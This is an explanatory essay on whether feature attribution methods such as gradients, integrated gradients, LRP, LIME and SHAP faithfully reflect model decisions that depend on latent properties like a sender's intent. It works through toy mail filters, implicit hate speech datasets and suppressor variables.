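# Faithfulness of feature attribution for latent properties of model inputs

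## Attribution methods and what it means for them to be faithful

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input, such as a word in a message or a pixel in an image, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap. An attribution is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model actually computed. Faithfulness is hard to establish even for a model that detects particular words, and it is harder when the model's decision depends on a latent property, which is not stated in any single word and must be inferred from several, such as what the writer of a message intends.

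Suppose a mail filter flags a message as malicious, and a heatmap colours "password" dark red, "urgent" a lighter red and "thanks" pale blue. An analyst might conclude that the filter would have passed the message if it hadn't contained "password", that one more "password" would have raised the score further, that the filter generally gives more weight to "password" than to "urgent", or that it has detected an attempt to steal credentials. Some of these conclusions can be true and others false without any change in the colours. Which ones the heatmap supports depends on the formula that produced it.

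### A filter small enough to check by hand

Let the filter count three words and add:

$$f(x) = -1 + 2x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3$$

Here $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the number of times "password", "urgent" and "thanks" occur in a message. The filter flags any message that scores above zero. This message contains "password" twice and the other two words once each, so $x = (2, 1, 1)$ and $f(x) = 5$.

Attribution has a canonical definition for linear models, according to *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025). *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) gives a closed form in which a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its value in a reference input. The reference input, usually called the baseline, represents the absence of the features. With the empty message $(0, 0, 0)$ as the baseline, the contributions are 4, 3 and −1. They add up to 6, the difference between this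 message's score of 5 and the empty message's score of −1.

When the message is instead compared with routine help-desk mail, which contains one "password" and one "thanks" and scores 0, the contributions become 2 for "password", 3 for "urgent" and 0 for "thanks". "Urgent" now contributes more than "password", although the filter has not changed. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first explains why the message scored higher than an empty page, and the second explains why it scored higher than ordinary help-desk mail. An analyst looking at a heatmap without a caption cannot tell which comparison it shows.

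### Gradients and relevance propagation

Saliency, the simplest gradient-based method, is the partial derivative of the output with respect to a feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Saliency measures how fast the output would change if a feature increased slightly. For the filter, it returns the weights themselves, 2, 3 and −1, so "urgent" ranks highest even though "password" contributed more to the score. Saliency needs no baseline, but it depends on each feature's units. A common version also takes the absolute value, which makes "thanks", with its weight of −1, appear to be evidence of malice.

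A worse problem is saturation, where a feature has pushed the output onto a plateau and the slope is close to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that restates these methods in one notation, illustrates this with $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993. The whole increase is due to $x$, the only feature, but the slope at $x = 1$ is 0.034.

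Gradient × input multiplies the slope by the value of the feature:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This extends the tangent line to estimate how much the output would drop if the feature fell to zero. So the method does have a baseline of zero, whether or not the user has thought about it. The estimate is exact for the filter (4, 3, −1). On the saturated curve it is again 0.034, because the tangent at the plateau does not reflect the curve's earlier rise.

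Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017, and it repairs this by looking at the whole climb:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The input moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$ as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The method multiplies a feature's average slope along this path by the distance the feature moves. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps. On the saturated curve the average slope is 0.993, all of which is attributed to the feature. In general, the scores must add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ because, by the chain rule, the change in $f$ along any smooth path is the sum, over features, of slope times movement.

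The total depends only on the two endpoints, but its division among the features also depends on the path. Changing the baseline can change that division completely. Sarpong and Commey use the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives each feature one half. From $(1, 0)$, it gives the second feature the whole total, since only that feature changes.

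A baseline is harder to choose for text, because a sentence has no obvious zero. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers, its embedding. A gradient-based method returns a score for every entry of that vector, so the user has to decide how to combine them into one score per token. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as candidate baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. The straight line between two embeddings also passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

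Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative with a rule for dividing a quantity. It starts with the whole output $f(x)$ and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit $j$ splits its share $R_j$ among the inputs $i$ that fed it, in proportion to what each sent:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection. The filter has one layer. Its words contributed 4, 3 and −1, and LRP divides the output of 5 in those proportions, which gives 3.33, 2.50 and −0.83. If the programmer treats the constant −1 as another input, the constant receives −1 and the words receive 4, 3 and −1. How to treat the constant is one of several hidden choices. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep the division stable, the γ-rule favours positive contributions, and users often apply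 different rules at different depths. Sarpong and Commey restate a result of Ancona and colleagues that the ε-rule reduces to gradient × input when applied throughout a network of ReLU units (units that pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero) without constant terms.

### Perturbation-based methods

The alternative to derivatives is to change the input and run the model again. Occlusion does this one feature at a time:

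$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus i})$$

where $x^{\setminus i}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced by its baseline value. For the filter and the empty baseline the scores are 4, 3 and −1 once more. They also settle the analyst's first conclusion, and against the analyst. Without "password" the message scores 1, which is still above zero, so the filter would have flagged it anyway. The word with the darkest colour was not decisive.

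LIME perturbs many features at once. It switches random subsets of words off, records the output each time, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

A mask $z$ has a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed, and $x_z$ is the message that remains. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ counts masks close to the original message more heavily, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the simple model short. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution, and they describe how the output responds on average across this neighbourhood of edited messages. On the filter, an unpenalised fit recovers 4, 3 and −1 exactly. For continuous features, however, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, cite an earlier proof that LIME's expected coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the partial derivatives,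 which for this filter would mean proportions of 2, 3 and −1. So how LIME perturbs the input can change which word ranks first, even on a model with three weights.

SHAP takes its formula from Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula gives the average change in the output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one by one. In the filter, "password" raises the output by 4 whenever it is added, so it receives 4. The exact sum needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use sampling. One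 of them, KernelSHAP, is LIME with a special choice of weights and no penalty.

Most of what SHAP hides is in $v(S)$. A model cannot run on half an input, so something must fill the gaps. The *interventional* version fills them with values from a set of background data, regardless of the features that remain:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

The *conditional* version draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. It agrees with the interventional version when the features are independent, which they seldom are in real data. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal and average zero. At the input $(1, 1)$, the interventional scores are 1 and 0, while the conditional scores are ½ and ½ because $x_1$ can be inferred from $x_2$. Researchers have defended both versions.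 According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues object that the conditional version confuses association with causation, while Aas and colleagues object that the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur. The conditional version is hard to defend as an account of what a model computed, because it can credit a feature the model never uses. But the objection to the interventional version still stands, since a model's behavior on impossible inputs may be a poor guide to its behavior on real ones.

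### Totals, and the choice of output

Almost all the methods agreed on the filter, but only because its score is linear. Many classifiers report a probability instead. If the filter passes its score through the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, the flagged message has a probability of 0.993 of being malicious and the empty message 0.269. The decision on every message can stay as it was, with the threshold at 0.5. The scores for "password", "urgent" and "thanks", worked out from the formulas above with the empty message as baseline, then look like this:

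| Method | Explaining the score | Sum | Explaining the probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (signed) | 2, 3, −1 | 4 | 0.013, 0.020, −0.007 | 0.027 |
| Gradient × input | 4, 3, −1 | 6 | 0.027, 0.020, −0.007 | 0.040 |
| Integrated gradients | 4, 3, −1 | 6 | 0.483, 0.362, −0.121 | 0.724 |
| LRP (constant not counted as an input) | 3.33, 2.50, −0.83 | 5 | 0.662, 0.497, −0.166 | 0.993 |
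| Occlusion | 4, 3, −1 | 6 | 0.262, 0.113, −0.004 | 0.371 |
| LIME (equal weights, no penalty) | 4, 3, −1 | 6 | 0.456, 0.345, −0.094 | 0.707 |
| SHAP | 4, 3, −1 | 6 | 0.462, 0.351, −0.088 | 0.724 |

The values in the gradient rows have fallen sharply for the same message because the probability has saturated. The occlusion values have shrunk too, because removing any one word barely changes the probability when the other words already bring it close to 1.

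The probability rose by 0.724 from the empty message to this one, and only integrated gradients and SHAP distribute exactly that amount. The property is *completeness*: the scores sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output,

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sarpong and Commey classify LRP as a complete method, but under the conservation rule they give for it, the scores sum to $f(x)$. This equals the difference between $f(x)$ and the baseline output only if the baseline output is zero.

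*Linearity* is a property of the method, and has nothing to do with whether the model is linear. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs:

$$\phi(af + bg) = a\,\phi(f) + b\,\phi(g)$$

If an attribution method is linear, the heatmap for the sum of two filters' outputs is the sum of their heatmaps. Signed saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP are all linear for a fixed baseline or fixed background data, because differentiating, integrating, subtracting and averaging all preserve sums. Saliency with absolute values is not linear. Completeness and linearity are together the premises of an impossibility theorem about what such scores can reveal, even though both seem like modest requirements for an attribution method.

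Completeness is also weak evidence that the scores are right. A method that gave "password" all 6 points and the other words none would still produce the correct total.

In 2022 Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement is evidence about the model only when the methods share a baseline, a way of filling in absent features and other such choices; otherwise it reflects those choices. The table supports their argument, since saliency and integrated gradients rank the words differently on a filter whose workings are fully known, and neither ranking is wrong. They propose that anyone who publishes a heatmap complete a ten-item checklist, which includes the output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline and the number of samples. This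 makes heatmaps comparable but does not establish whether they are faithful.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

The heatmap in the invented case highlights words that a security expert might have picked, which makes it easy to believe. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers on language models kept confusing an explanation's believability with its accuracy about the model. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) adopts a version of this distinction in which an explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction and *plausible* if people find it convincing.

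An attribution can look plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. If a filter had learned to flag messages by some quirk of their footer, a heatmap that highlighted the footer would look wrong but be faithful, while one that highlighted "password" would look sensible but mislead. The second case is the dangerous one. Lyu and colleagues point to work on recidivism, college admission and credit in which a model relied on race or gender and an unfaithful explanation could hide the fact. A match between a heatmap and the words that human annotators marked as evidence also does little to show that the heatmap is faithful, because the annotators marked what would have convinced them, which may not be what the model used.

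### Several meanings of "faithful"

"Reflects the reasoning process" is still too vague to test, and Lyu and colleagues found no established consensus on how to measure faithfulness. Two years later, Sarpong and Commey say that researchers measure it "in several inequivalent ways". Very small examples are enough to show the differences.

Many researchers test an attribution by deleting the words with high scores and checking that the output drops more than when they delete low-scoring words. Others test it against a known mechanism. They pick a model whose rule they can read directly, or plant a telltale word in the training data and confirm that the model uses it, then check whether the method ranks the words the model uses near the top. Suppose a filter outputs 1 if a message contains "password" or "passcode" and 0 otherwise, and a message contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't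 change the output, so occlusion gives both words a score of zero. Those scores are correct for single deletions but badly wrong as a description of the rule, which depends only on those two words. SHAP gives each word one half, which is closer to the rule but suggests that deleting one word would lower the output, when it wouldn't.

Faithfulness can also mean that the scores predict what the model does on changed inputs. Potyka and colleagues defined this precisely for classifiers with continuous features. Their *local qualitative faithfulness* requires that, when a feature has a positive score, raising it slightly raises the output and lowering it slightly lowers the output, with the reverse for a negative score. *Quantitative faithfulness* also requires the changes in output to be proportional to the scores.

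The linear score of the three-word filter shows how predicting small edits differs from predicting removal. Adding one more "password" raises the score by 2 and adding one more "urgent" raises it by 3, so the saliency scores of 2, 3 and −1 predict small edits perfectly. The contributions of 4, 3 and −1 rank these two words in the wrong order for small edits, but they correctly predict deletion, since removing every "password" lowers the score by 4 and removing "urgent" lowers it by 3. Even though the mechanism is simple and fully known, two different sets of scores are each faithful to it in one sense.

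Even the sign of an attribution score may be correct only for small changes to the input. Potyka and colleagues consider an anomaly detector that outputs $\sigma(x^2)$, which reacts to any value far from zero. At $x = -0.5$ its output is 0.56. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, but raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73, so no single sign is correct for both changes. The closer the input is to zero, the smaller the region in which a sign can be trusted. They prove that any locally faithful method must agree in sign with the gradient, except possibly where a score is zero, and recommend the gradient wherever the data are continuous and the classifier is differentiable. The result is of limited use for text, because a word is either present or absent and can't change by a small amount.

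Predicting a model's outputs accurately does not establish how the model produces them either. In another of their examples, a credit model has learned to give everyone from one ethnic group a low score, and most people from that group in the data also have low incomes. A simple model that uses only income may then closely imitate the credit model for applicants similar to a given one. Much of the literature on LIME and related methods treated this kind of accuracy as faithfulness, which here would lead to the false conclusion that ethnicity played no part.

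### What the analyst asks and what the formula estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problem in terms of causal inference, where an *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer a given question. People use feature attribution to answer a counterfactual question about which features are responsible for an output. But the methods measure the local sensitivity of the output, or a contribution relative to a baseline that the analyst chose. Joshi and colleagues class this evidence as associational, the lowest of three levels, below intervention and counterfactual.

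That seems too harsh for perturbation-based methods. Deleting a word and rerunning the filter is an intervention on the input, and the same paper elsewhere puts changed prompts on the second rung. If the question is only what this filter would have returned for the edited message, rerunning it gives the answer. Rerunning it is not enough when the analyst means something broader by "responsible", for example that a more careful writer would have got the message through. The paper also claims, in its list of failures, that saliency maps stay stable when someone randomises the model's weights. Sarpong and Commey, who cite the same line of experiments, report that plain gradients and integrated gradients do change, and that the methods that fail are guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which both alter the backward pass.

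Joshi and colleagues are plainly right that a heatmap for one message doesn't establish which words matter to the filter in general. A heatmap shows $f(x_0) - f(x_0^{\setminus i})$ or a slope at a single input $x_0$. A claim about general importance concerns the average $\mathbb{E}_x[f(x) - f(x^{\setminus i})]$ over the messages the filter will receive, and one input provides little evidence about that average unless the model is very simple. Even in the three-word filter, "password" contributes more than "urgent" to this message's score only because it occurs twice; "urgent" has the larger weight per occurrence.

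The analyst's last and most ambitious conclusion, that the filter recognised an attempt to steal credentials, is false because the filter only counts three words. But a far more capable classifier that did infer the sender's aim could produce the same three colours.

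## What it means for a decision to depend on a latent property

A filter that infers what a sender wants has only the message to work from, just like a filter that counts words. Write $z$ for the latent property, with $z = 1$ if the sender wants to steal credentials and $z = 0$ otherwise, and $u$ for everything else that shapes the message, such as its topic and the sender's employer and habits of style. Then

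$$x = g(z, u), \qquad f(x) = r\big(h(x),\, x\big)$$

Here $g$ is the process by which the sender produces the message, $h(x)$ is the model's internal estimate of $z$, and $r$ turns that estimate, possibly together with other features of the message, into the output.

No decision depends on $z$ directly, since two identical messages get the same score even if one comes from a thief and the other from the help desk. Saying that a decision depended on the sender's intent therefore means two things, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that $h(x)$ tends to be higher for messages with $z = 1$. The second is that the output would have changed if $h(x)$ had been different and everything else that feeds the output had stayed the same.

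In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found signs of such a gap in language models. The study adapts the lens model from the psychology of judgment and splits a language model's judgment into two steps: encoding the text in an internal representation, and turning that representation into an answer. Laubrock asked six open-weight models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, testing each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this reversed ranking, since it would affect all texts alike.

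This doesn't quite prove that the models had formed an estimate of authorship. Classifiers that saw only short word sequences also separated the texts, so the activations may just have preserved the wording. That explanation is less convincing for Laubrock's other task, judging whether statements with and without negation are true. Classifiers trained on the activations were at or near ceiling accuracy for every model in that task, yet several models without assistant training didn't use the information in their answers. A heatmap computed for such an answer explains the answer, and may show no trace of an accurate estimate in the model's activations.

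### Intent, perception, cues and proxies

Human readers can also misjudge what a writer intends. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) wanted to learn from past records whether polite complaints get faster replies. In their causal diagram, a writer intends a property and writes a text, a reader perceives some property in the text, and that perception affects the outcome. To recover the effect of intent from the records, they assume, among other things, that intent and perception agree. That assumption is reasonable in their experiment on product reviews, because reviewers choose a star rating to make their opinion known. It is a bad assumption for phishing, where the sender succeeds only if the reader gets the intent wrong, so $z$ and $h(x)$ need separate symbols.

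The features themselves also need sorting. A cue is a feature, or a group of features, from which one can infer $z$. A link to a counterfeit login page is a cue to theft, because the sender put it there to carry out the theft. A proxy merely correlates with $z$. Many companies' mail servers add an "external sender" banner to messages from outside, and since most thieves write from outside, their messages usually have the banner. But the server adds it whatever the sender wants. If the company hires an outside payroll firm, a filter that relies on the banner will start to suspect payslips. (Pryzant and colleagues use "proxy" for something else, a noisy label for the property that comes from a classifier or word list.)

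### Three questions about one heatmap

An analyst who looks at the heatmap for a flagged message may want to know which features the model used, which ones carry information about the sender's aim, or which ones would have been different if the sender had had a different aim. In symbols:

- The model uses feature $i$ if changing $x_i$ alone can change $f(x)$.
- Feature $i$ carries information about $z$ if $P(z \mid x_i) \neq P(z)$.
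- Feature $i$ would have differed if $g_i(z, u) \neq g_i(z', u)$, where $z'$ is the other aim and $u$ is the same on both sides.

Only the definition of use mentions the model. The other two concern the senders and their messages, so their answers would be the same if nobody had built a filter.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages, half of them from outside. Thieves sent 100 of the outside messages and 10 of the inside ones, which came from hijacked accounts. All 110 of these messages mention a password and link to a counterfeit login page. None of the honest messages link to such a page, but one in ten mentions a password. The filter adds one point for the banner and one for "password" and ignores links. The table below describes an outside thief's message, which has all three features, and includes the scores from the two versions of SHAP, with the 1,000 messages as background data.

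| Feature | Used by the filter | Share of thieves among messages with it (11% overall) | Present if the same sender had been honest | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | Yes | 20% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| "Password" | Yes | 55% | Probably not | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Counterfeit link | No | 100% | No | 0 | 0.56 |

Interventional SHAP correctly gives the link zero, since the filter ignores it. Conditional SHAP gives the link the highest score of the three features, because it is strong evidence that the other two are present. The conditional score would badly mislead an analyst who wanted to know what the filter used, and the zero would mislead one who wanted the best evidence of theft. Neither version shows which features would have been different in an honest message from the same sender. Both give the banner a positive score, although the honest message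 would have had it too.

The same thing happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey records of 25,535 people. Interventional SHAP gave no credit to body mass index, which was left out of the model, but conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues call the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them should depend on the purpose. Credit for unused features is sometimes what a researcher wants. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional version recovered more of those genes than the interventional one.

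Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make a similar argument based on what different users need to know. A regulator may want to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician whether a clinical model relies on confounded features, and a developer which features the model doesn't use. They argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. One reason is that a model may use a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the target, to cancel noise in another feature. They also warn against confusing a change in the model's output with a change in the world. For example, treating a symptom may not affect the underlying condition. Likewise, deleting "password" from a thief's message may get it past the filter without changing the sender's intent to steal.

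A large language model can also fail to use a cue that it can identify when asked. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had the better record of past accuracy. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, had it choose between the two claims. Then they swapped the records and measured how much more often the model chose a source's claim when that source had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap changed its choices by 0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time, and the swap changed its choices by 100 points. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it 98.8% of the time, and the swap changed its choices by 33 points.

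The two questions came in separate prompts, so Qwen's 99.5% shows only that it could extract the cue when asked. It may not have done so while choosing. Either way, a heatmap of its choice could faithfully leave the records uncoloured, even if a human reader would find them relevant.

### Hard cases for the definitions

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless question about stopping a program. Across all messages to a chatbot, "kill" may well be more common among people who want to hurt someone, so the word alone carries information about intent. In this sentence, "process" removes nearly all of that information. A definition that looks at one feature at a time is therefore misleading, and one should also check whether $P(z \mid x)$ changes when a feature changes and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Deleting "process" leaves "How do I kill a Python?", which might be about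 a snake. A model that handles the question well could give "process" a strong negative score for harm and "kill" a score near zero.

Scores can also mislead when the cue is outside the part of the input that receives them. Suppose a model flags a conversation only if an earlier turn mentions poison and the latest message asks for a quantity. A user asks about poisoning a neighbour's dog, then writes "How much would I need?", which would be harmless after a question about painting a bedroom. If the software keeps the earlier turn fixed and scores only the latest message, a complete method has to divide the whole rise in the output among the words of that message. The scores are correct for that comparison, but they highlight harmless words and leave out the mention of poison that made them alarming. The input $x$ therefore has to include everything the model reads.

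Some intentions don't affect the wording of a message. A patient and a burglar might both ask, "What time does the pharmacy on Mill Road close?" If the burglar would have sent the same words with an honest aim, then $g(1, u) = g(0, u)$ and every feature would have been the same. The best possible estimate of $z$ is the share of burglars among people who send that question. A model might still flag the question, and a heatmap might highlight "pharmacy" and "close". That heatmap could be entirely faithful to the model, but it wouldn't be evidence about this sender.

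A coded insult may convey the property in a single word, but only to people who know the code. In their review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as ordinary words that some users give hateful meanings. Word vectors learned from general text don't reflect those meanings, and a filter that blocked the words would flag many harmless messages about fruit and software. Whether "banana" carries information about hostility therefore depends on whose messages are counted.

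### Implicit hate speech

Implicit hate speech raises several of these problems at once. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) define it in *Latent Hatred* as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or individual. They collected tweets from accounts of American hate groups and used a classifier and lists of slurs to remove the openly offensive ones. Crowdworkers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicitly hateful and 13,291 as not hateful.

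The best model at the time, a version of BERT (an early language model) trained on these labels, reached an F1 of 70.4 at separating the two. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are hateful with the share of hateful tweets the model flags, on a scale up to 100. A simpler classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases reached 64.4. So the words carried a lot of information about the label even without slurs, but some of it probably came from proxies. BERT flagged tweets with identity terms such as "Jew" and "Black" too often, because those terms were common in the hateful training examples.

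In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that the best model missed, 15% contained coded symbols, such as the hashtag #WPWW for "white pride world wide". In another 19%, the hostility came from how statements that were harmless on their own related to each other. For example, the "and" in "I like him and he's white" suggests that the speaker likes him because he's white.

A Persian dataset published five years later shows a far larger gap between open and indirect hate. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, had three native speakers label 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022. A LLaMA-3 model fine-tuned on the data scored an F1 of 84 on explicit hate. On implicit hate it scored 2 for cultural and historical references, 4 for sarcasm and figurative language, and 5 for other indirect forms. (The paper gives the overall figure for implicit hate as 3 in one place and 4.4 in another, but the gap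 is enormous either way.)

These scores are weak evidence that language models cannot detect implicit hate. Only 7% of the hateful tweets, or roughly 220, were implicit, and with a fifth of the data held out, the test set would have contained just over 40 of them. The model had few examples to learn from, whereas BERT had thousands in 2021. The two datasets differ in language and sampling, so the comparison is loose, but the scarcity of examples probably explains part of the result. About 12% of the errors on implicit hate were tweets in which LLaMA-3 detected hate but named the wrong target. GPT-5, which the researchers did not fine-tune, recognised some references that LLaMA-3 missed, including mockery of former president Hassan Rouhani through his campaign symbol, a key, but it also flagged harmless figurative remarks more often.

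One of the tweets LLaMA-3 missed ends with "what colour rope do you prefer, you British-bred mullahs?" The writer is calling for a hanging, but phrases it as an offer of choice and doesn't say outright that they want anyone dead.

### Can scores over words identify something that is not a word?

Cases like the rope tweet suggest an argument that feature attribution is the wrong tool for latent properties altogether:

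1. A feature attribution gives numbers to the features of an input and to nothing else.
2. In text, those features are words or tokens.
3. A latent property such as hostility is not a word.
4. So none of the numbers belongs to the latent property.
5. An explanation can identify the property behind a decision only if some part of the explanation belongs to that property.
6. So scores over words cannot identify the latent property behind a decision.

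The first two premises are true by definition. The third holds up well, even for coded hate. The hashtag #WPWW nearly states the property, but a journalist may quote it without sharing the sentiment. Premise 5 is the weak point, because an explanation can indicate something without containing an entry for it, provided the reader can infer the rest.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs on altered copies of one message. If two models give the same outputs on all those copies, they get the same scores, even if they work differently inside. Suppose one filter searches for the word "password" and another recognises any mention of a login secret, however it is phrased. For "Please send me your password today" and every copy of it with words deleted, both filters return 1 if "password" is still there and 0 if it isn't, so their heatmaps are identical. But only the second filter would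 flag "Please send me what you type to log in". A heatmap of the first message therefore can't show which filter is in use, though a single run on the second message could.

Defenders of attribution can reply that scores may still locate the cues. People can often locate the evidence for implicit hate. Bokaei and colleagues' own annotators marked the question about the colour of the rope as the evidence in that tweet, although the paper says that implicit hate "is not in any localisable token". Such evidence is harder to locate than the evidence for explicit hate. Annotators agreed less about it (0.44 against 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and marked longer passages (31% of a tweet on average against 17%).

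LLaMA-3 was much worse at this. When the researchers had it mark the hateful passages itself, its F1 fell from 58 on explicit hate to 14 on implicit hate. Marking passages is a separate task from attribution, and the researchers computed no attribution scores, so this result isn't evidence against attribution. In 80% of the implicit cases it got wrong, LLaMA-3 marked nothing, mostly because it hadn't recognised the hate, and no method can locate cues that a model didn't use.

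The reply is right that the scores can help an analyst check whether a model relied on a proxy they already suspect. Suppose a better model flags the rope tweet. If the high scores fall on "mullahs" and not on "rope", the model has probably relied on the mention of a group that often appears in hateful tweets. But if the high scores fall on "rope", the analyst still doesn't know whether the model connected the rope with hanging or merely learned to associate the word with other hateful tweets. The analyst could start to find out by testing the model on a tweet about a climber choosing the colour of a new rope.

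## Features the model uses that carry no sign of the property

Like a cue or a proxy, a suppressor variable can receive a high attribution score. It carries no information about the latent property, but a model can use it to cancel noise in a feature that does.

Suppose a mail filter receives two numbers for each message. One, $x_1$, is how urgent the message sounds. The other, $x_2$, is how urgent mail from the department named in the signature sounds on average. Zero is the company average for both. In every department's mail, half the messages come from thieves, who write one point more urgently than the department's average, while honest senders write one point less urgently. With $z = 1$ for theft, $z = -1$ for honest mail and $n$ for the department's average,

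$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

and $n$ is independent of $z$. Let $n$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A filter that sees only $x_1$ is then right 69% of the time at best, because some departments always sound desperate. A filter that sees only $x_2$ might as well toss a coin. But a filter that computes $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly and is never wrong.

A thief's message with $z = 1$ and $n = 2$ has $x = (3, 2)$ and $f(x) = 1$. Because the filter is linear, gradient × input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and interventional SHAP with background data that average zero all return $(3, -2)$.

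Half of every department's mail comes from thieves, so the department is no evidence that the sender is honest. On a heatmap, however, it would look like strong evidence of honesty. The attribution of −2 is still correct about the filter, which would have returned 3 if $x_2$ had been zero.

Conditional SHAP gives $(0.82, 0.18)$, so the two versions of SHAP differ even in the sign of the department's score. Knowing only that the urgency is 3 raises the expected value of $z$ from 0 to 0.64. Also knowing the department's average removes the remaining uncertainty and raises the expected value to 1, and conditional SHAP assigns half of that second increase to $x_2$.

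### Which methods score a suppressor

In real data the noise in two features seldom matches exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general case:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights are proportional to

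$$\left(1,\; -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\right)$$

The second weight corrects for the noise in $x_1$. Given $x_2$, the best guess of that noise is $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, which the classifier subtracts. This reduces the noise variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_1^2(1 - c^2)$. If the noise terms are uncorrelated, $x_2$ is useless, so its weight is zero.

The suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative feature. With $s_1^2 = 1$, $s_2^2 = 0.15$ and $c = -0.8$, its weight is about twice as large. An analyst therefore can't exclude suppressors by looking only at the highest-scoring features.

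Wilming and colleagues derived what a range of methods would return in this setting. Applied to the filter and the thief's message, their analysis gives these numbers:

| Method | $x_1$ (urgency) | $x_2$ (department) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and LIME up to a common factor | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, partial dependence, interventional SHAP | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual explanation (smallest change that reaches the decision boundary) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
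| Rise in mean squared error when the feature's weight becomes zero | 5 | 4 |
| Rise in mean squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 10 | 8 |
| Average output over all messages with the same value of the feature | 0.64 | 0 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 1 | 0 |

(For integrated gradients, their printed formula squares the feature values, which doesn't follow from the method's definition. The correct score is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so a suppressor still gets a score unless its value equals the baseline.)

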